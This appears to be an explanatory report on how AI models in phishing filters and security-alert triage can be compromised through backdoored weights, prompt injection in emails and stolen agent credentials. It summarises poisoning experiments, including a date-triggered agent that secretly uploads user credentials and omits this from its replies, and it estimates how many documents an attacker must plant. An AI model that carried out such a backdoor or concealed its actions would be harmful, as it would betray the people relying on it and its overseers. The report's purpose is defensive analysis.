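# Compromised AI Models in Cyber Defence and the Risk of Undetected Phishing at Scale

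## AI in cyber defence and three ways it can be compromised

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to defend their computer networks. AI models filter incoming email, sort warnings from security software and, in some products, respond to attacks in progress. Much of this work concerns phishing, which uses messages or websites that impersonate someone trusted to obtain credentials, money or access. Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people, through any channel, into helping an attacker.

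A model that decides which messages are dangerous is a worthwhile target, because an attacker who can influence its decisions could get a phishing campaign classified as safe and delivered. The severity depends on where the model is deployed, what it is allowed to do, and what the attacker has taken over.

### One email, from the filter to the analyst

Suppose a fraudster posing as a regular supplier sends an accounts clerk an email asking the firm to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. What happens next depends on the firm's security products. This example assumes the firm uses Microsoft's, because Microsoft publishes detailed documentation for them.

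The mail filter receives the message first and checks the sender. Microsoft's filter uses SPF, a public list of the addresses that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM, a cryptographic signature. These checks catch a forged address, but they do not help if the attacker has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, so the filter must also assess the text. A language model has done part of this assessment since November 2024. Chitrakar (2024), in *Microsoft Ignite*, explained that attackers had begun using AI to hold long conversations with their targets, without links or attachments that would reveal the attack. Microsoft's model reads the text for the sender's intent and sorts threats into categories such as payroll fraud and invoice scams, so that the filter can stop them before delivery. The filter therefore needs access to every incoming message and the power to hold back any of them.

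A filter's miss rate is the share of attacks it labels harmless, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it labels as attacks. Chitrakar gives only a single figure, 99.995% accuracy in detecting attacker intent, but accuracy alone does not determine either rate. If one message in a thousand were an attack, a filter that let everything through would be 99.9% accurate but have a miss rate of 100%.

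Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises firms to strike a balance between blocking suspicious emails and sending them to junk folders, because blocking them all loses some legitimate mail and junking them all leaves users to sort it. The NCSC's *Phishing attacks* guidance describes a real case, which predates AI agents. A financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails carrying malware disguised as an urgent invoice. The filter stopped 1,750, a miss rate of 2.8%. The false alarm rate can't be calculated because the case doesn't include the number of legitimate emails blocked. People clicked on 14 of the 50 emails that arrived. Thirteen did no damage because the devices had up-to-date software. The other installed its malware, which the company detected and blocked when it tried to contact its operator. Staff reported 25 of the emails, some after clicking,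 and those reports were the first sign that any had got past the filter.

Some products can remove a message from the inbox after delivery. In a benchmark of its own email security product, Microsoft (2026) counts a threat as missed if the filter did not detect it before delivery. It credits the product with about 96% of post-delivery catches between February and April 2026. That figure appears to be a share of the malicious messages that some product removed, so it does not show how many stayed in the inbox.

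The clerk finds the email odd and reports it, which creates an alert in the firm's security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch the network and respond to attacks. The SOC then has to do alert triage, which means deciding which alerts are real attacks and which it can close. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), Microsoft says that 90% of reported emails are harmless and that an analyst needs up to 30 minutes to clear one. At that rate, analysts could spend up to 45 hours clearing the harmless emails in a hundred reports. Firms can also send suspicious messages to Microsoft for a verdict. According to Pinkston's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025), language models now do part of that grading, which human reviewers mostly did before.

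In this firm, the triage is done by an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Microsoft's triage agent starts automatically when the alert appears and assigns the alert to itself. According to Microsoft, it then analyses the body of the message, runs links and attachments in a safe environment, examines screenshots, consults threat intelligence and searches the firm's other security data. It leaves the incident open for a human analyst if it judges the threat real, and closes the alert if it judges the report a false alarm. Either way, it records an explanation that analysts can look up. The permissions Microsoft lists as required let the agent read security data, read email and its metadata, and manage alerts, but not send email.

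When the agent wrongly escalates a harmless message, an analyst reviews it and soon notices the mistake. A wrongly closed alert leaves a record, but nobody has a particular reason to open it, so more of these errors can go unnoticed as the agent's remit grows. In November Microsoft (2026) announced that the agent could triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue of its Defender security product.

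If the agent escalates the clerk's report, a second agent can reconstruct the attack and recommend a response, such as locking an account or isolating a device. Security teams approve the critical actions, but some responses happen without their approval. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered automatic disruption, which isolates devices, disables accounts and blocks internet addresses within limits set by policy.

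### Three situations that share a name

"Compromised" can mean that an attacker has corrupted the model itself, misled a sound model through what it reads, or stolen the accounts or tools it uses to act. The clerk's report may be wrongly closed in all three cases, but they differ in how the attacker gets in, how long the compromise lasts and how it is repaired.

#### Poisoned weights

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker can poison a model by corrupting its weights through the training data or the training process. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a word, date, name or other context. A poisoned triage model might classify thousands of alerts correctly but dismiss every alert that mentions a particular sender.

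An attacker can compromise the model without entering the firm's network. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers who control some of the training data and attackers who control the model's parameters, for example by offering a doctored model for others to download. If a filter keeps learning from incoming mail, anyone who can send it mail can add to its training data. NIST records that attackers once sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam classifier.

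*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes how the download route might work. A security team runs a model on its own machines to sort alerts, about 90% of which need no further investigation. After a few months of satisfactory trials, the team finds a fine-tuned version of the same model, meaning one that somebody has trained further for the task, with a better benchmark score. The team switches to this version, which contains a backdoor.

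A backdoor lasts as long as the firm runs the weights, and retraining may not remove it. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by a new owner and additional safety training. Replacing the model removes the backdoor only if the replacement was neither derived from the same poisoned model nor trained on the same corrupted data. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, a replacement model introduced the poisoning.

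#### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions or false claims in material the model reads, without changing the model's weights. NIST explains that this works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a model can end up following instructions in an email it was only supposed to analyse. The fake supplier's message might contain a passage, meant for the triage agent rather than the clerk, claiming that security staff have already cleared the message.

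This attack takes very little access. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no credentials or foothold inside the network and only sends traffic to the organisation's public services. The organisation logs the traffic, as it should, and the model later reads the logs. Attacking by email is at least as easy.

An injection normally lasts only while the planted text is in the model's context, which may mean a single alert. The attacker then has to repeat it in message after message, which gives defenders a pattern to look for. An injection could last longer in an agent that stores what it reads. Microsoft's triage agent stores "lessons" drawn from analysts' corrections, but only when an analyst chooses to teach the agent and saves the result, so a planted claim would have to fool the analyst as well.

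Replacing the model does not reliably fix the problem, because the new model will read the same email. It may resist the attack better, but it will remain vulnerable as long as it receives untrusted text and instructions through the same channel.

#### Stolen credentials and tools

A hijacked agent serves an attacker who has taken over its inputs, credentials or tools. An agent needs an identity to sign in and tools to act, so an attacker who takes over either does not need to alter the model. Attackers can hijack an agent through prompt injection or by stealing its credentials.

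Microsoft's setup instructions show why such credentials are attractive to thieves. The company recommends giving the triage agent a dedicated identity, but a firm can instead connect an existing user account, whose access the agent inherits. Because the agent stops working when its login expires, Microsoft suggests setting a distant expiry date for that account and monitoring it closely. The account is also incompatible with two Microsoft features that grant access for limited periods. A thief with this login might not need the model, since permission to manage alerts is enough to close the clerk's report directly.

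To do this, the attacker needs the login, administrative control over the agent, or control over something the agent relies on, such as a third-party plug-in. The compromise lasts until the firm revokes the credentials or repairs the tool, and replacing the model does not end it. Anyone with the same permissions as the agent can teach it, so a thief might be able to add lessons that would stay in use even after the firm revoked the credentials, until an administrator rejected them.

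An analyst who later finds the wrongly closed report cannot tell from the verdict alone what went wrong. Sign-in records may reveal a theft. Giving the same email to an unrelated model is a partial test, because an injection might also work on that model but a backdoor should not.

### Failing to report and taking part

A compromised defensive model can do harm by failing to raise an alarm. If it closes the clerk's report or describes an attack as routine, the attacker can carry on. Pandey and Bhujang deliberately study models that cannot call tools or run commands, and point out that a misleading label or summary from such a model is enough to delay a response.

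It can also carry out attacks, and which ones depends almost entirely on its permissions. The triage agent, with the rights Microsoft lists for it, cannot email the clerk's colleagues. Many other agents can do more because, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), agents often act with their users' permissions. If those include access to a mailbox, a hijacked agent could send the next fraudulent invoice from a colleague's real account. The message would pass SPF and DKIM checks because it really would come from the firm. The remaining technical defence is to detect unusual behaviour by the account. Microsoft's filter tries to do this, and in some cases blocks the account from sending more messages. An attacker in control of an agent with response powers could also disable the accounts of the people investigating.

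Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, proposes that a compromised agent should expose an organisation to no more risk than a compromised user would. This is a sensible limit on the actions an agent can take, but it helps less with the alerts an agent can ignore. An attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's account cannot close most of the alerts in the SOC's queue, but a compromised triage agent can do so with only the permissions its job requires.

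### From one closed alert to a whole campaign

When a compromised model wrongly closes one alert, defenders miss one phishing email. For it to let phishing through at scale, four conditions must hold. First, an attacker must have a realistic way to compromise the kind of model or agent that defenders use. Second, the compromise must go unnoticed both in testing before deployment and in daily use. Third, the attacker must be able to produce many messages that exploit the flaw and also deceive people. Fourth, other safeguards must fail to stop the attack before it does damage.

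The overall risk is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Success at one step can make another harder. For example, a backdoor triggered by a single username is difficult to find but covers very few attacks. One triggered by a phrase the attacker can paste into any email covers thousands, but the repeated phrase could make it easier to detect. Researchers also tend to measure the steps separately, on different models and tasks, so multiplying their results would not give a reliable estimate of the overall risk.

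The last link depends on whether other defences still work when the model fails. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, suggests live monitoring, logs of what agents do, and a way to halt them. Systems independent of the agent may also give some protection. If a compromised agent had closed all 25 reports in the NCSC's case, the company would have lost its first warning, but its devices would still have had their updates and it could still have caught the malware contacting its operator. The clerk's email contains no malware, so if the agent closes that report, the firm's remaining protection may be the NCSC's advice to confirm important requests by a second channel, which here means telephoning the supplier before paying.

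## Why one shared model can hide a whole campaign

A firm that checks email before delivery, and again when an employee reports a message, hopes the second check will catch what the first missed. If the two checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply. A filter that misses 5% of phishing and a triage agent that misses 40% would together miss only 2% of the phishing they both examine. Extra layers shrink this figure quickly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten weaker ones that each fail 10% of the time. If those ten fail independently, all of them fail in one of every ten billion cases.

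This arithmetic doesn't hold under common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same component. Two pumps on one power supply both stop in a power cut, however reliable each pump is. A mail filter and a triage agent that run on the same language model share any backdoor in its weights.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models that judge the same items. If the models' miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

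$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that miss 10% and 5% of attacks together miss only 0.5% if their errors are independent. If the worse model repeats every mistake of the better one, they miss 5%, the same as the better model alone.

These rates are averages over all attacks, but an attacker can choose messages the filter is more likely to miss. Suppose a firm receives a million phishing messages a year and its filter misses 5% of them. If every message in one campaign of 10,000 got through, the annual miss rate would rise only to about 6%.

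### Ten thousand messages

The figures in this example are illustrative, but the assumptions about employees are close to the findings of *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). In that study, 14,733 employees at one company fell for about 4% of simulated phishing emails and reported about 9%.

An attacker sends a firm 10,000 phishing messages. The filter misses 5%, so 500 reach staff. If 5% of those recipients fall for the message and 10% report it, the firm has 25 victims and 50 reports. A triage agent that recognises 60% of the reports raises 30 alerts.

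Suppose the filter cannot detect this campaign, because of a backdoor or for some other reason. All 10,000 messages arrive, producing 500 victims and 1,000 reports. A triage agent that runs on an independent model still recognises 60% of the reports and raises 600 alerts, while one that runs on the same model as the filter raises none.

| Situation | Delivered | Victims | Reports | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
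| Filter and triage both work | 500 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Filter blind, triage independent | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Filter and triage share the blind model | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |

If only the filter fails, the attacker gets twenty times as many victims, but the defenders also get twenty times as many alerts. Those extra alerts normally expose a large campaign, so it stays hidden only if the reporting channel fails too.

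A single report recognised as phishing can be enough to expose a campaign, because the SOC can then search for similar messages. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees made 918 reports of real phishing in five months, which led to the discovery of 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. About 10% of reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. At that pace, the independent triage agent in the example would raise about 60 alerts in the first five minutes, when the SOC could still remove many unread copies.

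An attacker who has created a blind spot only in the filter therefore has to choose between sending many messages and staying undetected. Each delivered message has a 6% chance of causing an alert (10% × 60%), so the chance that *n* messages cause none is 0.94 to the power *n*. That is about 50% for 11 messages, 5% for 50 and 0.2% for 100. Eleven messages produce an average of 0.5 victims, which might be enough for an attacker targeting one particular accountant but is useless for a mass campaign. If triage has the same blind spot as the filter, the attacker no longer has to make this choice.

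### How the campaign could still come to light

The table shows zero alerts only if the triage agent misses every report. If it recognised 1% of them, it would raise ten alerts. This could happen even with a shared model, because a triage agent may have evidence that the filter lacked, and the one described earlier runs links and examines screenshots. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* sent its reports to a second automated system that followed links. That system used more aggressive settings than the main filter, because a false alarm at that stage would not block anyone's mail.

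The 600 alerts are also uncertain, because a 60% recognition rate could mean that the agent catches six in ten messages from every campaign or every message from six in ten campaigns. If the messages are near-copies of each other, the second is probably closer to the truth. The independent agent would then have up to a 40% chance of missing the entire campaign, however many messages the attacker sent.

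*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) provides some evidence for this kind of clustering. It tested models on 23,100 emails based on 3,300 templates, and looked for templates on which a model got the original and all its variants wrong. Qwen-2.5-72B consistently classified 43 phishing templates as valid email. Adding metadata to the messages cut that number by more than half. In the basic test, Gemini-3.1-Pro made a milder consistent error, classifying some phishing as spam. Two models that make such different errors would be more useful together than two copies of either.

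Some victims may also realise what has happened and report it. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 6% of employees who fell for a simulated attack reported it immediately without being told that it was a test. That would be 30 of the 500 victims in the example. If their reports go to the blind triage agent, it will close those as well. But the reporting button in that study had a checkbox for people who had clicked the link or opened the attachment, and about 96% of the victims who reported ticked it. A firm that sent every ticked report straight to a person would get about 29 warnings that the model could not close.

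Other warnings come from outside. If the clerk pays a fraudster's invoice, the real supplier will eventually ask for its money. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that Google's incident-response business investigated in 2025. The victim organisation noticed first in 52% of cases, an outside party raised the alarm in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%, often to demand a ransom. The figures don't measure how often outside warnings fail, because they exclude intrusions that nobody ever noticed. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone detected it. A warning after two weeks could end a phishing campaign, but most of the 500 victims would probably have handed over their passwords or money by then.

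A shared blind spot may only delay discovery, but the delay helps an attacker who can use a stolen password within minutes.

### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

Running triage on a different model from the filter helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors.

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and these failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two of the 48 programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.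 Imperfect diversity still helped, since letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, which a security team would want to buy. One Google model and one from the company Writer had no public link that Kim and colleagues knew of. They gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a firm that bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

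Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a much larger panel could not exceed about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

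Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain. Chen also found that, at equal quality, a diverse group of models beat repeated use of one.

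How a firm combines the models' verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A SOC can send a report to an analyst whenever any model flags it, instead of requiring a majority, though this produces more false alarms. If two models each wrongly flag 5% of harmless reports, independently of each other, analysts will have to review almost 10% of the harmless reports.

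Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from a different family is a weak safeguard by itself. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Lower correlation helps so little because two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent.

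It is also unclear how much of the overlap comes from shared components, because some items are hard for every model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined several defences built around one model and attributed 71% of the association between their failures to case difficulty. Kohli, by contrast, found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on its main dataset. To isolate the effect of a shared model, researchers would have to change the model while keeping the defences around it fixed.

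All these studies measure ordinary mistakes. A backdoor should not carry over to an unrelated model, so a second model may protect against poisoned weights better than the correlations suggest. But models from different vendors are not necessarily unrelated. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that they typically learn from overlapping public data, which an attacker may have poisoned. A second model also helps less against prompt injection, which can mislead both models.

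Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that relying on one algorithm for all decisions of a type is less harmful than critics suppose. They accept that using different algorithms brings better information, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. In the phishing example, though, even a much worse second model is useful. If it recognised only 20% of reports, it would raise 10 alerts instead of the shared model's 30 in the normal case, but 200 instead of none when the filter could not detect the campaign.

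### From one firm to many

The same reasoning applies to the many firms that buy one vendor's model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers a hidden rule that lies dormant in many organisations' agents until a common signal triggers mass deletion of files. For the attack to succeed, the rule must be present, survive until needed and receive its trigger. The agents must have the authority to act and valuable targets within reach, and recovery must fail. The attack also needs a way to reach many agents, such as a widely used model, a shared memory that someone poisons later, or messages that spread from agent to agent.

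Blocking any one of the six basic conditions stops the attack by every route, while closing one route to the agents leaves the others open. Matsuoka therefore favours controls outside the model, such as a separate program that refuses forbidden actions and backups that agents cannot touch. The separate program works less well against hidden phishing, because closing reports is part of a triage agent's job, so the firm has to rely more on other ways to notice the attack.

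Matsuoka cautions that experiments have demonstrated each type of component, but have not shown that anyone has combined them or that each would work as well in combination. Up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack and no forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of any released model. The analysis treats each condition as either true or false and does not multiply probabilities, so it can identify what an attack would need and where a defender could interrupt it, but cannot estimate how likely the attack is.

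The phishing example has the same limitation. The most important missing number is how often the triage agent misses phishing messages that the filter has already missed. Ghanem proposes a ratio for AI systems that write and check software. The equivalent here is the triage agent's miss rate on those messages divided by its miss rate on phishing in general. The ratio is 1 if the two checks fail independently. If triage misses everything the filter misses, its miss rate in the example rises from 40% to 100%, giving a ratio of 2.5.

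To measure it, a firm could give both systems the same messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends a similar test for five fraud-detection agents, using identical transactions that include unfamiliar types of fraud. This would reveal ordinary mistakes that the systems share, but it would reveal a shared backdoor only if one of the test messages happened to contain the trigger. A firm could therefore measure a ratio of 1 and still receive no alerts when the real campaign arrived.

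## Experiments that poison the model itself

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that the answer given in each example becomes slightly more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong. An attacker who adds examples that always pair a certain phrase with a wrong answer can therefore teach the model to answer wrongly whenever the phrase appears.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Users often suggest an answer, and the clean examples teach the model to answer Lima even when the user suggests Quito. The poisoned examples begin with a short, meaningless phrase and teach the model to agree with the user. After training, when a user suggests Quito, the model answers Quito if the phrase is present and Lima if it is absent.

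The phrase appears only in the poisoned examples, and the clean examples still reward correct answers to ordinary questions, so the model gets worse only on questions containing the phrase. It answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the poisoning. The attack success rate is the share of questions containing the phrase on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion, and it can approach 100%. An owner who tests the model only on ordinary questions would miss the attack. In a poisoned phishing filter, the inputs would be emails and the wrong answer would be "harmless".

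### A poisoned alert classifier

Karlsen and Eilertsen, whose scenario of a security team downloading a doctored model appeared earlier, also ran the experiment that comes closest so far to testing a poisoned defensive model.

They constructed 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each contained a user's name, a line of text such as a warning that a named program had run, and a label. To poison this dataset, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, and kept another 100 of her malicious alerts for testing. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights) and Qwen3 4B (4 billion), and restricted their output to "benign" or "malicious".

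| Model | Accuracy on held-out alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look like a large improvement while hiding a complete blind spot. Both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's test alerts, but the rest of the table gives much weaker support to the claim that they otherwise worked well.

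The clean models also missed many of Alice's alerts, although nobody had taught them anything about Alice. Poisoning raised the miss rate by 80 percentage points for Llama but only 29 for Qwen. Fine-tuning can create blind spots even without an attacker. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) found that Foundation-Sec, a security model based on Llama, missed malicious scripts that used a short alias for one common command. The original Llama missed none of these scripts. Foundation-Sec classified the standard versions better than Llama did, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness.

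The accuracy figures are a bigger problem. In a mix of 850 benign and 150 malicious alerts, a program that labels every alert benign scores about 85%. The poisoned models scored slightly worse, at 82.7%. They look good only in comparison with the models before fine-tuning, which scored far below the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The exact scores suggest that the original Qwen called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert benign. The poisoned dataset had 1,100 alerts, and Karlsen and Eilertsen held back a tenth of it, or 110 alerts. The poisoned models' 82.7% is 91 out of 110, and the original Qwen's 17.3% is 19 out of 110. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if this explanation were right. The original Qwen did call all of Alice's alerts malicious, and it would be an odd coincidence if two different poisoned models got exactly the same score some other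 way. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models missed, so their results can't rule this out.

If this explanation is right, the experiment produced two classifiers that dismiss every alert, rather than two with a backdoor. The security team in the scenario expects to investigate about one alert in ten, so it would soon notice a model that never escalated any. Running the same malicious alerts through the poisoned models under other users' names would show whether they have a backdoor, because a model with one would still escalate most of those alerts.

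### A backdoor that waits for a date

A better-controlled experiment shows that a backdoor can be very selective. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) played an attacker who trains an agent and publishes it for others to download. They started with about 9,000 conversations, written by a language model, in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing commands. They made two copies of each conversation. In the clean copy, the system date falls before 2026. In the poisoned copy, the date is 2026 and the assistant issues one extra command, which uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The assistant's reply to the user is the same in both copies, so it never mentions the upload.

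They trained six poisoned agents from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and tested each on 1,000 requests with either date. With the 2026 date, the agents uploaded the credentials on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests. With an earlier date, they did so on at most 0.6%. The poisoned agents also issued the correct command for 88% to 90% of ordinary requests, about the same as agents trained only on the clean copies. Karlsen and Eilertsen's results don't include this kind of evidence that the model behaves normally without the trigger.

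None of the poisoned agents' replies mentioned the upload in the main test. The agents had learned this from training replies that left the upload out, without any reward for secrecy. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the same upload into the original model's conversation history, that model mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. A SOC therefore can't rely on the explanation a triage agent records with each verdict, because a poisoned agent could produce a sensible explanation for a verdict that the trigger caused.

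Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so adding clean examples did not prevent the backdoor. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and four runs with the same data and almost the same training error had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

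Clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When there were fewer, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to keep it from misfiring on ordinary requests, which is easy for someone who controls the whole dataset.

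A date would be a convenient trigger for a phishing campaign. The attacker would not have to put a trigger phrase in every message, and agents at many firms would start missing phishing on the same day. Tests before that day would find nothing unless the testers changed the date. However, an agent that dismissed all phishing from then on would also dismiss other criminals' phishing, and a SOC might notice that its agent had stopped escalating anything. A narrower condition, such as a date combined with a supplier's name, would avoid this. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that any condition the model can read, such as a region, account or topic, could serve as a trigger, but they tested only the date.

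A monitor that checked every command caught all the uploads, but it would be less likely to catch a wrongly closed alert, because that looks like routine work.

### How reliable a blind spot has to be

Most experiments with poisoned agents measure how often the agent takes a harmful action. One success may be enough for an attacker who wants to steal credentials, but an attacker hiding a phishing campaign needs the agent to fail on nearly every report, because a single report it recognises as phishing can expose the rest.

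The earlier example of 10,000 phishing messages shows the difference. Staff sent the triage agent 1,000 reports, and a working agent recognised 60% of them. Suppose the agent has a backdoor that works on 99.6% of the reports, the lowest rate in SilentCall, and judges the other four or so normally. The chance that it would raise no alert is only about 9%. If the backdoor worked half the time, the agent would raise about 300 alerts. As before, these figures are less certain if near-identical messages succeed or fail together. Even so, an attack success rate of 50% or 80%, which would be alarming in an agent that can run commands, may be too low to conceal a campaign.

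### Poisoning the text that models first learn from

The experiments above assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning data. An outsider might instead try to poison a vendor's pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly web text from which a model first learns language. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

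*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, with a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

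Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and would be of little use for hiding phishing. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such a backdoor could make an agent act, and whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The models imitated good examples, learned to prefer safer answers, and practised command-line tasks for a reward. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run the attacker's program.

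Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. In the largest model, the path triggered the attack within 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, while the rare string did so on 10.5%. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% for the path and 1.8% for the string. The models almost never ran the program without a trigger, and they performed as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

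Some of the gap between the triggers probably comes from the tasks used to test them. Hu and colleagues tested the file path in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program can be a normal step. They tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, excluding requests to download or install anything. Models trained without the poison never ran the attacker's program on either set of prompts, so the poison still caused the behaviour.

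A phishing attacker could choose an ordinary-looking trigger that belongs in the message, such as a supplier's name. An analyst would see nothing strange, and a filter could not remove the trigger without damaging legitimate mail.

The way the poisoned documents were written also made a large difference. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger by running the program. Others were ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the connection between the trigger and the program as a fact. With the file-path trigger in the largest model, the prose produced the 92.7% success rate, while the conversations produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a copied conversational pattern more easily than a learned fact. Ordinary prose is also harder for a developer to filter out.

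### Who could plant half a million documents

One-thousandth of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 75 million words, or 750 books of 100,000 words each. Hu and colleagues spread this text over roughly 500,000 short documents.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text an outsider could get into a training collection through comments on web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted poisoned comments into archived copies of pages, then processed the pages as a developer might. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. About 72% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove poor-quality text. Multiplying these figures gives about a 0.13% chance that a poisoned comment aimed at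 a random page would end up in the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, and about 385 million to plant 500,000. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page had no comments, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments in the first case and 13 million in the second. An automated spam operation could plausibly post 6,500 comments, but 13 million comments about the same trigger would be much harder to hide. Graf and colleagues warn that even their basic estimate may be too high because of websites' protections against bots.

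Poisoning an agent may take more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues ran five additional experiments with that number, and the backdoor never worked. With 2,500 documents, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries. If so, an attacker would have to plant far more text than Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Someone who ran a large network of websites, supplied ready-made datasets or worked for the developer could do this more easily than someone posting comments.

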